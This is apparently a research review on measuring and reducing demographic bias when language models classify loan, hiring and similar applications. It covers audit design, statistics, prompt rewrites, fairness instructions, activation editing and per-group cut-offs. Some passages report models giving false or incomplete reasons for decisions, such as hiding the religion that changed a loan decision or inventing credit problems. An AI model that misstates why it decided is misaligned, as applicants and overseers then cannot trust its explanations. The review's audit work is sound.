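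One test added a sentence about the applicant's religion to 2,500 loan applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision changed. For one applicant, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version of the application and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other.

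Arcuschin and colleagues also checked their method on a model with known biases, varying the instructions as well as the applications. They added biased instructions to Gemma 3 27B's prompt and told it either to hide the bias or to state it openly. The method found 34 of 40 hidden biases and correctly excluded all 40 open ones. A similar test could measure the effect of a biased class description, but it would need to compare a suspect clause with a neutral one. The researchers were checking their detector and did not make that comparison.

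A stated reason can also be false. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* found that some models, when choosing between equally qualified candidates, cited "better formatting" even though the CVs were formatted similarly. A tester should check each reason against the application, not just count how often it appears.

Tests of the reasons models give can also produce false alarms. Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave five models a fixed decision and asked them to justify it for people from different groups. Fixing the decision is a good way to isolate the explanation. All eight measures, such as length and tone, showed highly significant differences across up to 400 pairs.

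Veldanda took the absolute value of each difference and tested whether it was greater than zero. If a model writes 110 words for the woman and 100 for the man in half the pairs, and the reverse in the other half, neither sex gets longer explanations on average. But the average absolute difference is 10 words, so the test would still find a disparity. A better test would compare the differences between groups with the differences between two names from the same group, or between two runs with the same name. Veldanda also reports signed differences, which avoid this error.

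### When the audit's format changes the result

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) studies how the format of an audit affects its findings. An earlier benchmark on charitable aid had found that the same models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage, and specified their main test before collecting any data. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.

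The models rated single applications, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked groups of four. The researchers varied the names on the applications and kept the criteria the same. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for the number of tests, and the reversal did not appear.

The models ranked the four applications as equal every time, whether they differed only in names suggesting different races or only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. The instructions allowed ties, and a tie is a sensible answer for otherwise identical candidates, so this format reveals very little about bias. The ties don't show that the models are fair, or that they recognised the test and hid a preference.

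Vohra and Ravikiran therefore also used groups of four applications of different quality. Across many groups, they rotated the names so that each race appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each position. The models never tied all four candidates, but they favoured whoever was listed first. Being listed first gave a candidate an advantage of 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect. The difference was within the margin of error, so the order effect was at least comparable to the demographic effects but not clearly larger.

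An order effect of that size could easily distort a test of a description. If the male version of an application always came first when the description included the suspect clause, the clause would appear to favour men even if it had no effect. Judging each application in a separate request avoids this problem. If the real system ranks people side by side, the tester should reproduce that format and rotate the order.

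Vohra and Ravikiran also found a serious error in their own test of paraphrases. With one reworded instruction, Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale. But the test schedule had assigned the groups different applications. Even with the original wording, applications with Black names averaged 2.96, compared with 3.39 for those with White names. When the researchers compared groups on the same applications, the effect of the rewording shrank to 0.01 points. Tests should therefore pair every application with every group under every wording, or at least use each application equally often for each group.

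### Longer prompts and random variation

A suspect text is often longer than a neutral one, and the extra length alone could change decisions. When Morla and colleagues added a request to reason step by step before deciding, they controlled for this with an instruction of almost the same length (107 characters against 101) that did not ask for reasoning. On their main model, Claude Haiku, the spread between groups relative to random variation was similar under both instructions, so they found no sign that prompt length drove the results.

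The control told the model to "apply the stated criteria uniformly", which could itself reduce bias. A safer control for testing class descriptions would add an irrelevant fact of the same length, such as the bank's opening hours.

Morla and colleagues also measured how much the models' answers varied when the request stayed the same. Claude Haiku repeated its score only 34.8% of the time. With temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at zero, Llama 3.1 8B did so 97.3% of the time, but it still sometimes changed its decision.

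Random variation can look like bias when a study compares many groups. Suppose a model's scores vary randomly and group membership has no effect. The difference between the highest and lowest of six scores will still be larger on average than the difference between two, because six scores offer more chances for an extreme value. For scores that follow a bell curve, the ratio is:

average range of six scores / average difference between two scores = 2.534 / 1.128 = 2.25

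In an early draft, Morla and colleagues compared the spread across six groups with the difference between two repeated runs. They got a ratio of about 2.4 and interpreted it as substantial bias, but almost all of the ratio came from comparing six values with two, because six values tend to spread wider by chance.

Their corrected test shuffles the group labels among the six versions of each application and recalculates the differences between group averages. Repeating this 10,000 times shows how often chance produces a difference as large as the real one. The same approach could test a description with several groups, if the tester shuffles labels only among versions of the same application.

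### Paraphrases, repeated runs and many comparisons

An experiment with one neutral text and one suspect text can show that those two texts differ. It can't show that mentioning men generally has this effect, however many applications it includes. The tester should write several versions of each text and use them all on the same pairs. For example:

| Text | Gaps for five paraphrases, in points | Average |
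|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0, 1, 1, 1, 2 | 1 |
| Suspect | 9, 11, 12, 14, 14 | 12 |

Every suspect paraphrase produces a larger gap than every neutral one. If the clause had no effect, all 252 possible arrangements would be equally likely, so the probability of this one would be about 0.4%.

Repeated runs reduce random variation in each answer but don't add new applicants or wordings. Counting three runs on 1,000 pairs as 3,000 pairs would therefore make the results look too certain. For their scores across six groups, Morla and colleagues recommend 36 applications with three runs each. They estimate that this gives a 97% chance of detecting a shift in one group's scores half as large as the model's random variation. A test of yes-or-no decisions will usually need many more applications, as the wide interval for 100 loan pairs shows.

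Testing many clauses also increases the risk of a false alarm. If 20 harmless clauses each have a 5% chance of appearing significant, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each clause needs a p-value of at most 0.05/20 = 0.0025. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them in turn with 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075 and so on, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the clauses it flags.

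Benjamini–Hochberg is probably the better choice for screening a long policy, because a lawyer or loan officer can review the flagged clauses. Bonferroni makes more sense if the bank will act on a single flag without further checks.

Before seeing the results, the tester should decide which comparisons to group together. Morla and colleagues originally planned to include every comparison, but changed the plan because some comparisons used overlapping data. They report that four results were significant under the revised plan, six under the original and three under a stricter correction.

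If no clause produces a significant effect, the tester still needs to know whether the experiment could have detected one. To check this, Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial differences to their triage rankings. When they added a difference of 0.50, they recovered 0.48 on average, but their estimates for differences of 0.05 and 0.10 were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A lender can run a similar check by adding an openly biased instruction, such as "approve men more readily", and seeing whether the test detects its effect.

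The lender should also decide in advance how large a gap it would ignore. In the loan example, the 1-point gap under the neutral text was not significant, but its 95% interval runs from about −0.8 to 2.8 points. If the lender regards a gap of 2 points as serious, 1,000 pairs are too few to rule one out, even under the neutral text.

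## Does rewriting the description, or telling the model to be fair, work?

If a test shows that a clause widens the gap between groups, the easiest remedy is to edit the text, because this needs no retraining. A lender can delete references to protected groups, replace vague criteria or add an instruction to be fair. Each can help, but some edits have widened the gap, and results vary so much between models that a lender can't assume an edit has worked.

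### Deleting words that name a group

The simplest way to find such words is to search with a fixed list, which would catch "men" but might miss "headscarf". In *NLPGuard*, Greco, Zhou and colleagues (2024) compared a list with human and machine readers. They extracted the 400 words that most strongly pushed a classifier towards labelling Wikipedia comments as toxic. The table shows how many of those words each reader linked to one of the nine characteristics that UK equality law protects.

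| Reader | Words marked (of 400) |
|---|---|
| Fixed list of 51 terms | 9 |
| First expert | 72 |
| Second expert | 66 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-Turbo) | 93 |
| Crowd workers | 108 |

ChatGPT agreed with the experts more than the crowd workers did. On Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, ChatGPT scored 0.67 and 0.56 against the two experts, while the crowd workers scored 0.48 and 0.44. ChatGPT also marked more words than either expert, so a person should still check what it flags.

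Greco and colleagues then deleted the marked words from the training data and retrained the classifier. The number of protected words among the 400 most influential fell from 93 to 40, but 19 of those 40 were new. In a similar test on political posts, 16 of the 200 words that most suggested a negative opinion were protected words before the deletion. There were still 16 afterwards, 14 of them new. Deleting whole sentences worked better on those posts, leaving 8 protected words.

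This study edited training data, not class descriptions, and counted influential words instead of measuring gaps between groups. Editing a prompt doesn't retrain the model, so new words can't become influential in the same way. But the remaining criteria may still refer to proxies for a protected group. Suppose a lender deletes "men" from its description and keeps "people who work more than 40 hours a week". If 60% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants work those hours, a model that follows the criterion exactly will have an approval rate 25 percentage points higher for men.

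Deleting a word or phrase can also change what the clause means. Without the age, the CLUES explanation "Patients over the age of forty are liver patients" becomes "Patients are liver patients", which labels everyone as ill. Rewriting or dropping the whole clause is safer. Some references to a protected group are harmless, such as the word "women" in the all-female contraceptive task.

### Replacing vague criteria with specific ones

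A lender could replace "reliable applicants" with "applicants with no payment more than 30 days late in the past two years". This leaves less for the model to fill in from its own associations. The lender can also use repayment records to test whether people who meet the criterion repay more often.

The hiring studies described earlier suggest that subjective criteria leave more room for bias, but none compared vague and specific versions of the same criterion on the same candidates. The wedding experiment changed only the description, and the edit helped, but that experiment used photographs.

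A specific criterion can also be unfair, like the one about career breaks. And the record has to contain the information the criterion needs. If the lender doesn't supply payment records, a criterion about late payments could lead to more invented reasons like those in the mortgage audit.

### Telling the model not to discriminate

An anti-bias instruction is even easier to add, and early results were encouraging. Tamkin and colleagues (2023) found that sentences such as "it is illegal to discriminate" reduced bias between matched versions of a case, according to *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning* (Cherepanova, Lee and colleagues, 2024).

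Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) report in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* that a similar instruction removed GPT-4 Turbo's racial gap in mortgage approvals without reversing it. In their 2025 revision, which covers several generations of models, they conclude that simple prompt changes can reduce the disparities at low cost.

The mortgage audit by Agarwal and colleagues gives a much less encouraging picture. It tested three instructions:

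- The *soft* instruction asked for fair decisions that comply with US credit law.
- The *explicit* instruction told the model to use only the applicant's finances, and said that the neighbourhood's racial makeup must not affect the decision or the reasons.
- The *role* instruction told the model that it was a fair-lending examiner and that any influence from the neighbourhood's makeup would be illegal.

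The table shows how much more often each model denied an application when the home was in a minority neighbourhood, in percentage points.

| Model | No instruction | Explicit | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.6 | Near zero | 1.8 |

The explicit instruction more than halved the largest gap but slightly widened Qwen's. The role instruction widened the gap in three of the four models. The soft instruction, probably the closest to what a lender would write first, raised Qwen's gap from 4.1 points to 6.8, the largest increase in the study.

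### When the instruction changes the reasons

The instructions also made the models' reasons for denial less useful to applicants in minority neighbourhoods. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 60 combinations of model, state and group. Without an instruction, the model gave the vague reason "Other" significantly more often for the minority neighbourhood in 20 of them. The number rose to 35 with the soft instruction and 29 with the role instruction.

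In Illinois, the soft instruction widened the gap in how often Qwen gave "Other" as a reason for denial. With the instruction, Qwen included "Other" in 68.1% of denials for Black neighbourhoods and 41.7% for the matched White ones, a difference of 26.4 points, compared with 14.9 points without it. Counting reasons alone would make the instruction look helpful, because Qwen gave fewer for the Black neighbourhoods than for the White ones (4.39 on average, compared with 5.21).

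Llama-3.1-8B showed no gap in how often it cited credit history without an anti-bias instruction, but each of the three instructions produced one. With the explicit instruction, it cited credit history significantly more often for minority neighbourhoods in 10 of 15 combinations of state and group. A lender that looked only at this model's denial rates would have chosen the explicit instruction as the best of the three, and would have missed that the model now more often told applicants in minority neighbourhoods about credit problems that nobody had recorded.

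US credit rules require a lender to give specific reasons for a denial, and Agarwal and colleagues think an unexplained "Other" comes close to breaking those rules.

### Why the lending results differ

Bowen's team stated the applicant's race, while Agarwal's team gave the neighbourhood's racial makeup and used much smaller models. It may be easier for a model to ignore one word about the applicant than a percentage it also associates with property values and wealth. Agarwal's team suggests that an instruction can draw the model's attention to demographics without stopping them from influencing its decisions.

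The chat format may also have weakened the instructions. The audit used a single format for every prompt, not the ones Llama-3.1, Mistral and Qwen were trained on, and a mismatch can affect how closely a model follows instructions. The experiment needs repeating with the right formats and larger models, but the hiring results are a reason not to expect too much improvement. In those results, large gaps remained despite anti-bias instructions once the prompt included a company's own text.

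The explicit instruction in the mortgage prompt was to ignore the neighbourhood's racial makeup, which didn't need to be in the prompt. A lender that doesn't want this information to count can leave it out of the application, which is more dependable than asking the model to disregard it. The address or other proxies may still reveal something about the racial makeup, but the model won't have the exact percentage.

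### Searching for an instruction that works

Cherepanova and colleagues first tried instructions they had written themselves, such as "Ignore sex completely when making predictions". These helped some models and not others, so the researchers searched for one that suited each model by having the model write its own. In each of 100 rounds, they showed the model some earlier attempts, with the approval rates each had produced for men and women, and had it write a new one.

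They also tried choosing which worked examples to put in the prompt. For each applicant, they picked similar people of the same sex and varied the share with a favourable label. Showing more favourable examples for women raised women's approval rate, eventually above men's.

The next table gives the results on the German loan data. Each cell contains the accuracy, then the lower approval rate divided by the higher one. A ratio of 1.00 means men and women had equal approval rates.

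| Model | No fairness step | Best instruction | Chosen examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 56%, 0.80 | 57%, 0.95 | 63%, 0.91 |
| Mistral 7B | 62%, 0.82 | 70%, 0.90 | 57%, 0.95 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 47%, 0.72 | 58%, 0.94 | 46%, 0.97 |

The instructions look like the better choice here because they brought the approval rates closer together and raised accuracy for all three models. Mixtral's ratio of 0.97 with chosen examples is less impressive because the model was right only 46% of the time. Random guessing would be right about half the time and would also treat men and women equally.

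However, the instructions would probably do somewhat worse on new applicants than these ratios suggest. Cherepanova and colleagues compared approval rates on the same cases they used for the final results, and generally reported instructions that had reached a ratio of at least 0.90 on those cases.

Equal approval rates can also hide unequal errors. On a US income dataset, choosing examples raised the ratio between the two sexes' approval rates from 0.86 to 0.99 for Mistral, where 1 means equal, with no loss of accuracy. But a similar ratio for error rates fell from 0.89 to 0.59.

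The study's prompts for another income dataset, Adult, contained a class description that could have caused some of the gap. It said that high earners tend to be well educated and "are married with a spouse". The researchers generated this description from the data and used GPT-4 to tidy the wording. They kept it fixed and varied only the fairness instruction that followed, so the study doesn't show whether deleting the clause about marriage would have worked just as well.

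### Stating a definition of fairness

Another approach is to tell the model exactly what kind of fairness to aim for. Most tests give the model one case at a time, but it needs information about the other applicants to equalise approval rates. In *Few-Shot Fairness*, Chhikara, Vedula and colleagues (2024) therefore gave models 12 people at once, six from each group. They presented each batch in five different orders and took a majority vote. A later version of the paper uses newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini.

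Each prompt defined one of four kinds of group fairness, including statistical parity and equality of opportunity. A batch passed if the groups' rates of favourable labels differed by no more than 20 points. With six people in each group, that allowed a difference of at most one person. In all 72 comparisons across three datasets, adding a definition raised the share of batches that passed. On the Adult data, for instance, the average share rose from 61% to 66% without worked examples, and on data about defendants it rose from 46% to 56%.

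Accuracy also fell in all 72 comparisons. Without worked examples, it dropped from an average of 67.8% to about 58%. Half of the people in every batch had a favourable true label, so random guessing would score 50%. The instruction therefore removed more than half of the models' advantage over guessing.

The accuracy loss came from how the models tried to meet the four definitions of fairness. A perfect classifier would have met all four in these batches, because each batch included, from each group, three people with a favourable label and three without. The researchers nevertheless describe the result as a trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

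The models did much better when told to treat two people alike if they differed only in a protected attribute. On Adult, the share of pairs with equal decisions rose from 62% to 99%. In that test, though, the model saw both versions of each person side by side, which made it easy to give them the same decision. When judging a real loan applicant, it would see only one version.

### Choosing examples for accuracy and fairness together

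Chhikara, Ghosh and Chakraborty (2025), in *SMITE*, searched for worked examples that would keep both errors and gaps low. Their method handles 20 cases at a time. For each case, it finds 15 similar past cases with the same protected attribute. The most similar one acts as a stand-in for the new case, and the others are candidates for the prompt. Because the stand-ins have known labels, the method can score each set of examples on them:

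score = 0.5 × error rate + 0.5 × approval-rate gap

It adds examples over ten rounds and keeps the set with the lowest score. The table shows the approval-rate gap between men and women on the Adult data, in percentage points.

| Model | No examples | Most similar examples | SMITE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 22.8 | 18.4 | 14.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 21.2 | 18.6 | 15.0 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 34.0 | 23.0 | 20.2 |
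| GPT-4o mini | 30.2 | 16.2 | 13.3 |

For Gemini and GPT-4o mini, showing the most similar past cases produced about four-fifths of the improvement. The extra search narrowed the gap by another 3 to 4 points in every model, and accuracy changed by no more than 2 points. The remaining gaps are large, at 13 to 20 points here and 17 to 21 points on the defendant data.

In its main example, the paper reports that Llama's score fell from 0.246 with random examples to 0.148. But its formula gives a final score of (0.242 + 0.148)/2 = 0.195, so the improvement is about half as large.

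The method also needs thousands of labeled past cases. If those labels record unfair decisions, counting the gap in the score limits how much unfairness carries over, but examples that reproduce the unfair pattern still score better on error rate.

### Asking a model to build fairer rules

In Talking Trees, the language model writes a readable decision tree, so a fairness instruction changes the rules themselves. In a test on the Adult data, Yakushev and colleagues told GPT-5 to make the tree as gender-neutral as possible, even if it performed worse.

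In the process log, the search for proxies went well beyond the first tree's opening test, which was on marital status. GPT-5 proposed removing that column and the one for family relationship, then occupation, and then weekly working hours, and predicted that the tree would perform worse without them. It also proposed raising the scores in branches where at least 60% of the people were women. A tree adjusted in this way has no test on sex, but its scores still depend on which sex is more common in each branch, which could raise its own legal questions in lending.

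The instruction considerably reduced both the approval-rate gap and the true-positive gap. It also somewhat lowered the AUC, the probability that the tree scores a randomly chosen high earner above a randomly chosen low earner. The tree still had a higher AUC than a lightly tuned standard tree.

Yakushev and colleagues also ran a much longer search for the best standard trees. Tuning for AUC gave an AUC of 0.831, with an approval-rate gap of 31.8 points and a true-positive gap of 13.2 points. Tuning for fairness could shrink the approval-rate gap to 9.6 points or the true-positive gap to 0.2 points, but it lowered AUC by 0.09 to 0.11. GPT-5's gender-neutral tree, which took one sentence to request, had a higher AUC than the trees tuned for fairness and smaller gaps than the tree tuned for AUC.

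When the researchers set the longer search to minimise only the gap, it always ended with a tree that gave everyone the unfavourable label. Both gaps were then zero, but the tree was useless. Any fairness target therefore also needs a minimum standard of accuracy.

A second experiment, on school performance, showed that protecting one group can harm another. The instruction again mentioned only gender. Yakushev and colleagues measured the largest gap between any group's rate of favourable labels and the overall rate. For gender, this gap fell from 9.9% to 6.9%. But when they also included groups defined by parents' education, the largest gap rose from 9.9% to 20.4%. Accuracy improved from 83.1% to 85.5%, so a school that checked only accuracy and gender would have considered the new tree an improvement.

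### Checking a description before using it

Suppose a lender's draft description says "Approve reliable family men with a settled career". A reviewer could check it in five steps:

1. Ask a language model to mark every word that names or suggests a protected group, and have a person review the list. "Men" refers to sex, and "family" suggests marital status, which US credit law also protects.
2. Rewrite each clause around what it was meant to measure. The new version might be "Approve applicants with no missed payments in the past two years and at least two years in their current job".
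3. Check that the application contains the information each criterion needs, that the criterion predicts repayment, and how many people in each group meet it. If 70% of men and 50% of women have spent two years in their current job, the lender should look for a measure of stable income that predicts repayment as well with a smaller gap.
4. Run the old and new descriptions on the same applications, using the model that will make the real decisions. Compare accuracy, approvals and reasons for refusal, and do this for every protected attribute on record, including those that the edit was not meant to affect.
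5. Test any anti-bias instruction separately from the rewrite. Keep it only if it narrows the gaps without making the decisions much less accurate or the reasons vaguer.

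## Can the model be changed so that biased wording has less effect?

Rewriting a description works only if someone can tell which words cause the gap. Karvonen and Marks could not tell this from Meta's company text, so they tried changing the model to reduce the influence of an applicant's race and sex regardless of the wording. Other researchers leave the model unchanged and change how they combine its answers or turn its scores into decisions.

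Such methods might weaken the model's own associations, such as a link between "competitive" and men. They might also block an explicit criterion in the description, such as "approve only men". Nearly all the evidence concerns the model's own associations.

### Moving activations to a midpoint

As a language model processes a text, each layer produces an activation, a list of thousands of numbers, for every word or part of a word. A concept such as sex often corresponds roughly to one direction in the space of activations. Affine concept editing moves every activation to the same position along that direction.

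Karvonen and Marks found the directions for race and sex with invented decision scenarios, not with the CVs they later used for testing. Let r₊ and r₋ be the average activations for two groups at one layer, and σ the standard deviation of each number in the list. The method has four steps:

1. Take the scaled difference between the groups: d = (r₊ − r₋) / (σ + 0.0001).
2. Shrink or stretch it to length 1: u = d / |d|.
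3. Find the midpoint between the groups on that direction: b = (r₊·u + r₋·u) / 2.
4. Move each new activation v to the midpoint: v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

v·u is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in v and u, which gives v's component along the direction. Karvonen and Marks applied the edit for race and sex together, at every layer and every position in the text. The edit doesn't require retraining the model.

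Suppose an activation had only two numbers. The average is (14, 9) for male versions of a record and (2, 1) for female versions, and the standard deviations are 4 and 2. The difference between the averages is (12, 8). Dividing it by the standard deviations gives (3, 4), and scaling that to length 1 gives u = (0.6, 0.8). The averages have components of 15.6 and 2.0 along u, and the midpoint is 8.8.

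| Version of a new record | Activation | Component | Change | Edited activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | (15, 6) | 13.8 | −5u = (−3, −4) | (12, 2) |
| Female | (5, 1) | 3.8 | +5u = (3, 4) | (8, 5) |

Both versions now have a component of 8.8, but they still differ by (4, −3), which is at right angles to u. Some of this difference is systematic, because the scaling in step 1 means u doesn't point exactly from one group's average to the other's, so the edited averages differ too. A later layer could in principle use the remaining difference, though that layer would also be edited.

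A simpler method sets the component to zero instead of the midpoint. In the example, this would move the male version by 13.8 and the female version by 3.8, to a position typical of neither group. In preliminary tests, the method worked for two models but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

### Results in hiring

Karvonen and Marks tested the edit on four open models, using the company prompts that had produced racial gaps of up to 12 percentage points. They varied both the names on the CVs and the text around them. After the edit, the gaps were typically under 1 point and always below 2.5.

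The edit also greatly reduced the gaps when a college affiliation was the only clue to race. The directions came from other material, in which names signalled race, so this is fairly good evidence that the models had treated the colleges as a sign of race and not just of prestige.

The next table shows the downside. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The last two columns give the share of candidates accepted with the company text.

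| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to correcting bias, but that can't fully explain the change in Gemma-3 12B. If the edit had only closed a gap, the new rate should lie between the two groups' old rates. Even with a 15-point gap, the largest in the study, the favoured group's old rate would have been about 61%, which is below the new rate. The edit apparently also raised acceptance rates for both groups. A lender that saw the same effect would have to reset its cut-off before using the model.

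The method requires access to the model's internals, so an employer that reaches GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4 over the internet can't use it. Someone also has to choose the groups in advance. Karvonen and Marks covered Black and White candidates and men and women, so a bias about age or religion could remain. They tested the method only on CVs from information technology, mostly without detailed job descriptions, and didn't test it on loan applications.

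### What other researchers found

There appears to be no direct replication, but several studies have tested related edits. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) had earlier searched two small models for a subspace, meaning a set of directions, that carried race. They varied applicants' names in university admissions and hiring tasks. Replacing each applicant's position in the subspace with the average over a batch of applicants cut Gemma 2B's bias by 37% to 57%. A subspace from the admissions task also helped in hiring, but the edit could fail when they changed the prompt's format or stated the applicant's race. A lender would therefore need to test the edit again each time it changed its prompt template.

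*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports a clearer success outside hiring. Editing the activations of six models reduced bias against the dialect more than prompting or further training did, on every measure.

*Fair on the Surface?* (2026) reports much less favourable results. In its tests, models recommended films and books to users who differed only in a sentence giving their gender. Removing the gender direction from five layers shrank the internal difference between the two versions in all three tests, which would look like an improvement to an auditor who checked only the model's internals, yet the recommendations became more different. For Qwen3-32B and films, the distance between the two lists rose from 0.36 to 0.76, on a scale where 0 means identical lists.

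A bias score can also fall because the model stops answering. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, studied a benchmark of questions about stereotypes, some of which have "unknown" as the correct answer. For those, the score works out as:

bias score = share answered × (2 × share of answers that fit the stereotype − 1)

This bias score can fall just because a model answers fewer questions. If a model answers 90% of the questions, and 60% of its answers fit the stereotype while 40% go against it, the score is 0.9 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.18. If it answers only 45%, the score halves to 0.09, though its preference hasn't changed. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering lowered the score in all 11 question categories, but on questions with a clear answer, where the score ignores "unknown" responses, it fell in only 8. When Li and colleagues checked 1,500 questions with a clear answer, 20.8% of the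 responses had wrongly switched to "unknown". Llama-3.2-3B didn't have this problem. In lending, the equivalent would be a model that refers every difficult case to a human and so appears to have no gap between groups.

Neither critique tested the midpoint method. *Fair on the Surface?* set the component to zero, which Karvonen and Marks had already found risky. The main test by Li and colleagues used a strength of 8, which by their formula reverses the component and makes it seven times as large.

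*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* suggests that moving two groups' activations by equal amounts may not affect their decisions equally. The study took 32 mortgage applications with White names that Gemma-3 12B had approved, and pushed their activations towards those for Black names. In some middle layers, a strong push turned almost all the approvals into refusals. Pushing applications with Black names the other way had little effect. In Qwen2.5-14B, applications with Black names were more sensitive. Moving both groups to the midpoint between their activations may therefore not move their decisions to a midpoint, which could be one reason that an edit changes the overall acceptance rate.

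One approach is to locate where in the model the attribute affects the decision before editing anything. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran, 2026) runs a model on two versions of a record and copies activations from one run into the other, one layer at a time. If the prediction changes, that layer carries some of the effect. The paper reports fairer predictions on several tasks, but its model learns from labelled rows and does not use class descriptions.

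### Removing several directions from image models

CLIP compares the vector for an image with the vectors for the labels, so an edit can act on those vectors directly. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* presents a method that trains a simple classifier to predict, say, gender from the vectors, removes the directions the classifier used and repeats the process. It then adds back a neutral value:

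edited x = x − Px + Pm

Here Px is the part of x that lies in the removed subspace, and m is an average over images whose group was hard for a classifier to predict. Adding Pm has much the same purpose as the midpoint in affine concept editing, and it slightly improved accuracy.

Removing one direction is not enough to hide gender. A new classifier could still identify gender from the edited vectors 92.9% of the time, compared with 94.7% before. Its accuracy fell to 67.7% after five directions were removed and 59.3% after ten, where guessing gives 50%. Removing more directions also destroys other information. Removing ten directions for race lowered accuracy on age from 60.2% to 47.5%.

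The researchers removed five directions and tested three models on photographs with 52 occupation labels. The labels stayed the same, so the test concerns the models' own associations rather than the wording.

| Model | Gap before | Gap after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ResNet-50) | 11.08 | 9.55 | 51.9% | 51.4% |
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 11.60 | 9.94 | 52.2% | 51.3% |
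| XVLM | 11.72 | 9.85 | 55.7% | 54.3% |

The gap shrank by 14% to 16%, which is modest compared with the hiring results. An older method, which replaces 100 individual numbers in each vector, did almost as well, with gaps of 9.63, 10.15 and 9.91.

It is also unclear what the gap measures. The paper's formula averages the difference in how often two groups receive each label. Those differences can add up to at most 200 percentage points, so their average over 52 labels can't exceed about 3.8 points, and the reported figures are too large to be that average. They are more likely true-positive gaps, which are differences between groups in how often the model correctly identifies people who have the same occupation.

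### Giving fairer reasoning more votes

A fairness reward model works from the outside. Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, have a language model reason through the same case 32 times. A second, smaller model scores every step of the reasoning for fairness from 0 to 1, and the average over the steps is the score r for that attempt. Each attempt then votes for its answer with a weight proportional to:

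e^(r/τ)

The setting τ determines how much fairness counts. In one example from the paper, about whether a defendant would reoffend, an attempt that relied on the lack of prior charges had a fairness score of 0.931, and one that cited race had a score of 0.699. With τ = 0.2, the fairer attempt gets e^(0.232/0.2) ≈ 3.2 times the weight, so at least eight of 32 attempts would have to be like it to outvote the rest. With τ = 0.01, one would be enough.

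To train the scoring model, Hall and colleagues collected 255,000 reasoning steps and had GPT-4o-mini mark each as biased or unbiased. Its marks matched human judgments 75% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 88% of the time.

Hall and colleagues then applied the scoring model to three tasks it had not seen in training. The gap in false positives between Black and white defendants fell by 25% to 75% with no loss of accuracy. Gaps in moderating online comments fell by up to 40%, and the gender gap in identifying occupations from biographies fell by more than 20%. The method also helped with Mistral-7B, whose reasoning was not in the training data, though for defendants the true-positive gap was wider than with an ordinary majority vote. The study compared groups within real data and did not vary the class descriptions.

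The scores depend on what the reasoning mentions. Hall and colleagues expect the method to miss subtler biases. These are common in hiring and lending, where Arcuschin and colleagues found that models often don't mention the attribute that changed their decision. GPT-4o-mini also sometimes marked a step as biased merely because it mentioned a group, and the scoring model counts every step equally, even those that don't affect the conclusion.

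### A different cut-off for each group

The last place to intervene is after the model has produced a score. Hardt's team proposed setting a separate cut-off for each group so that qualified people have the same chance of approval whichever group they are in. FairCrowd does something similar for approval rates.

Suppose a sentence about men lowers every woman's score by 0.10. A lender that approves men at 0.60 and women at 0.50 would make the same decisions it would have made without the sentence. The lender doesn't need to know which words lowered the scores or have access to the model's internals. But if the sentence lowers some women's scores by 0.02 and others' by 0.20, no single cut-off for women can correct for both.

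The legal objection is that a man who scores 0.55 is refused while a woman with the same score gets the loan, solely because of sex. That looks like disparate treatment, even if the aim is to correct a bias. Since 1991, US employment law has explicitly banned different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment-related tests. The lender could reply that the scores were already biased by sex, but a court might well ask why it didn't fix the description. Affine concept editing is probably easier to defend, because it applies one formula to everyone and doesn't require the applicant's group at the time of the decision.

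Separate cut-offs can also close a gap without helping anyone, if the lender only raises the cut-off for men. Tan and colleagues check for this in their benchmark of image classifiers by testing whether a method leaves any group worse off than a well-tuned ordinary model does. Many of the specialised methods they tested brought no reliable improvement by that standard.

### What would happen to "approve only men"?

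None of these studies tested an edited model with a class description that openly favours one group, so the answer must be inferred from how the methods work and from a few related results.

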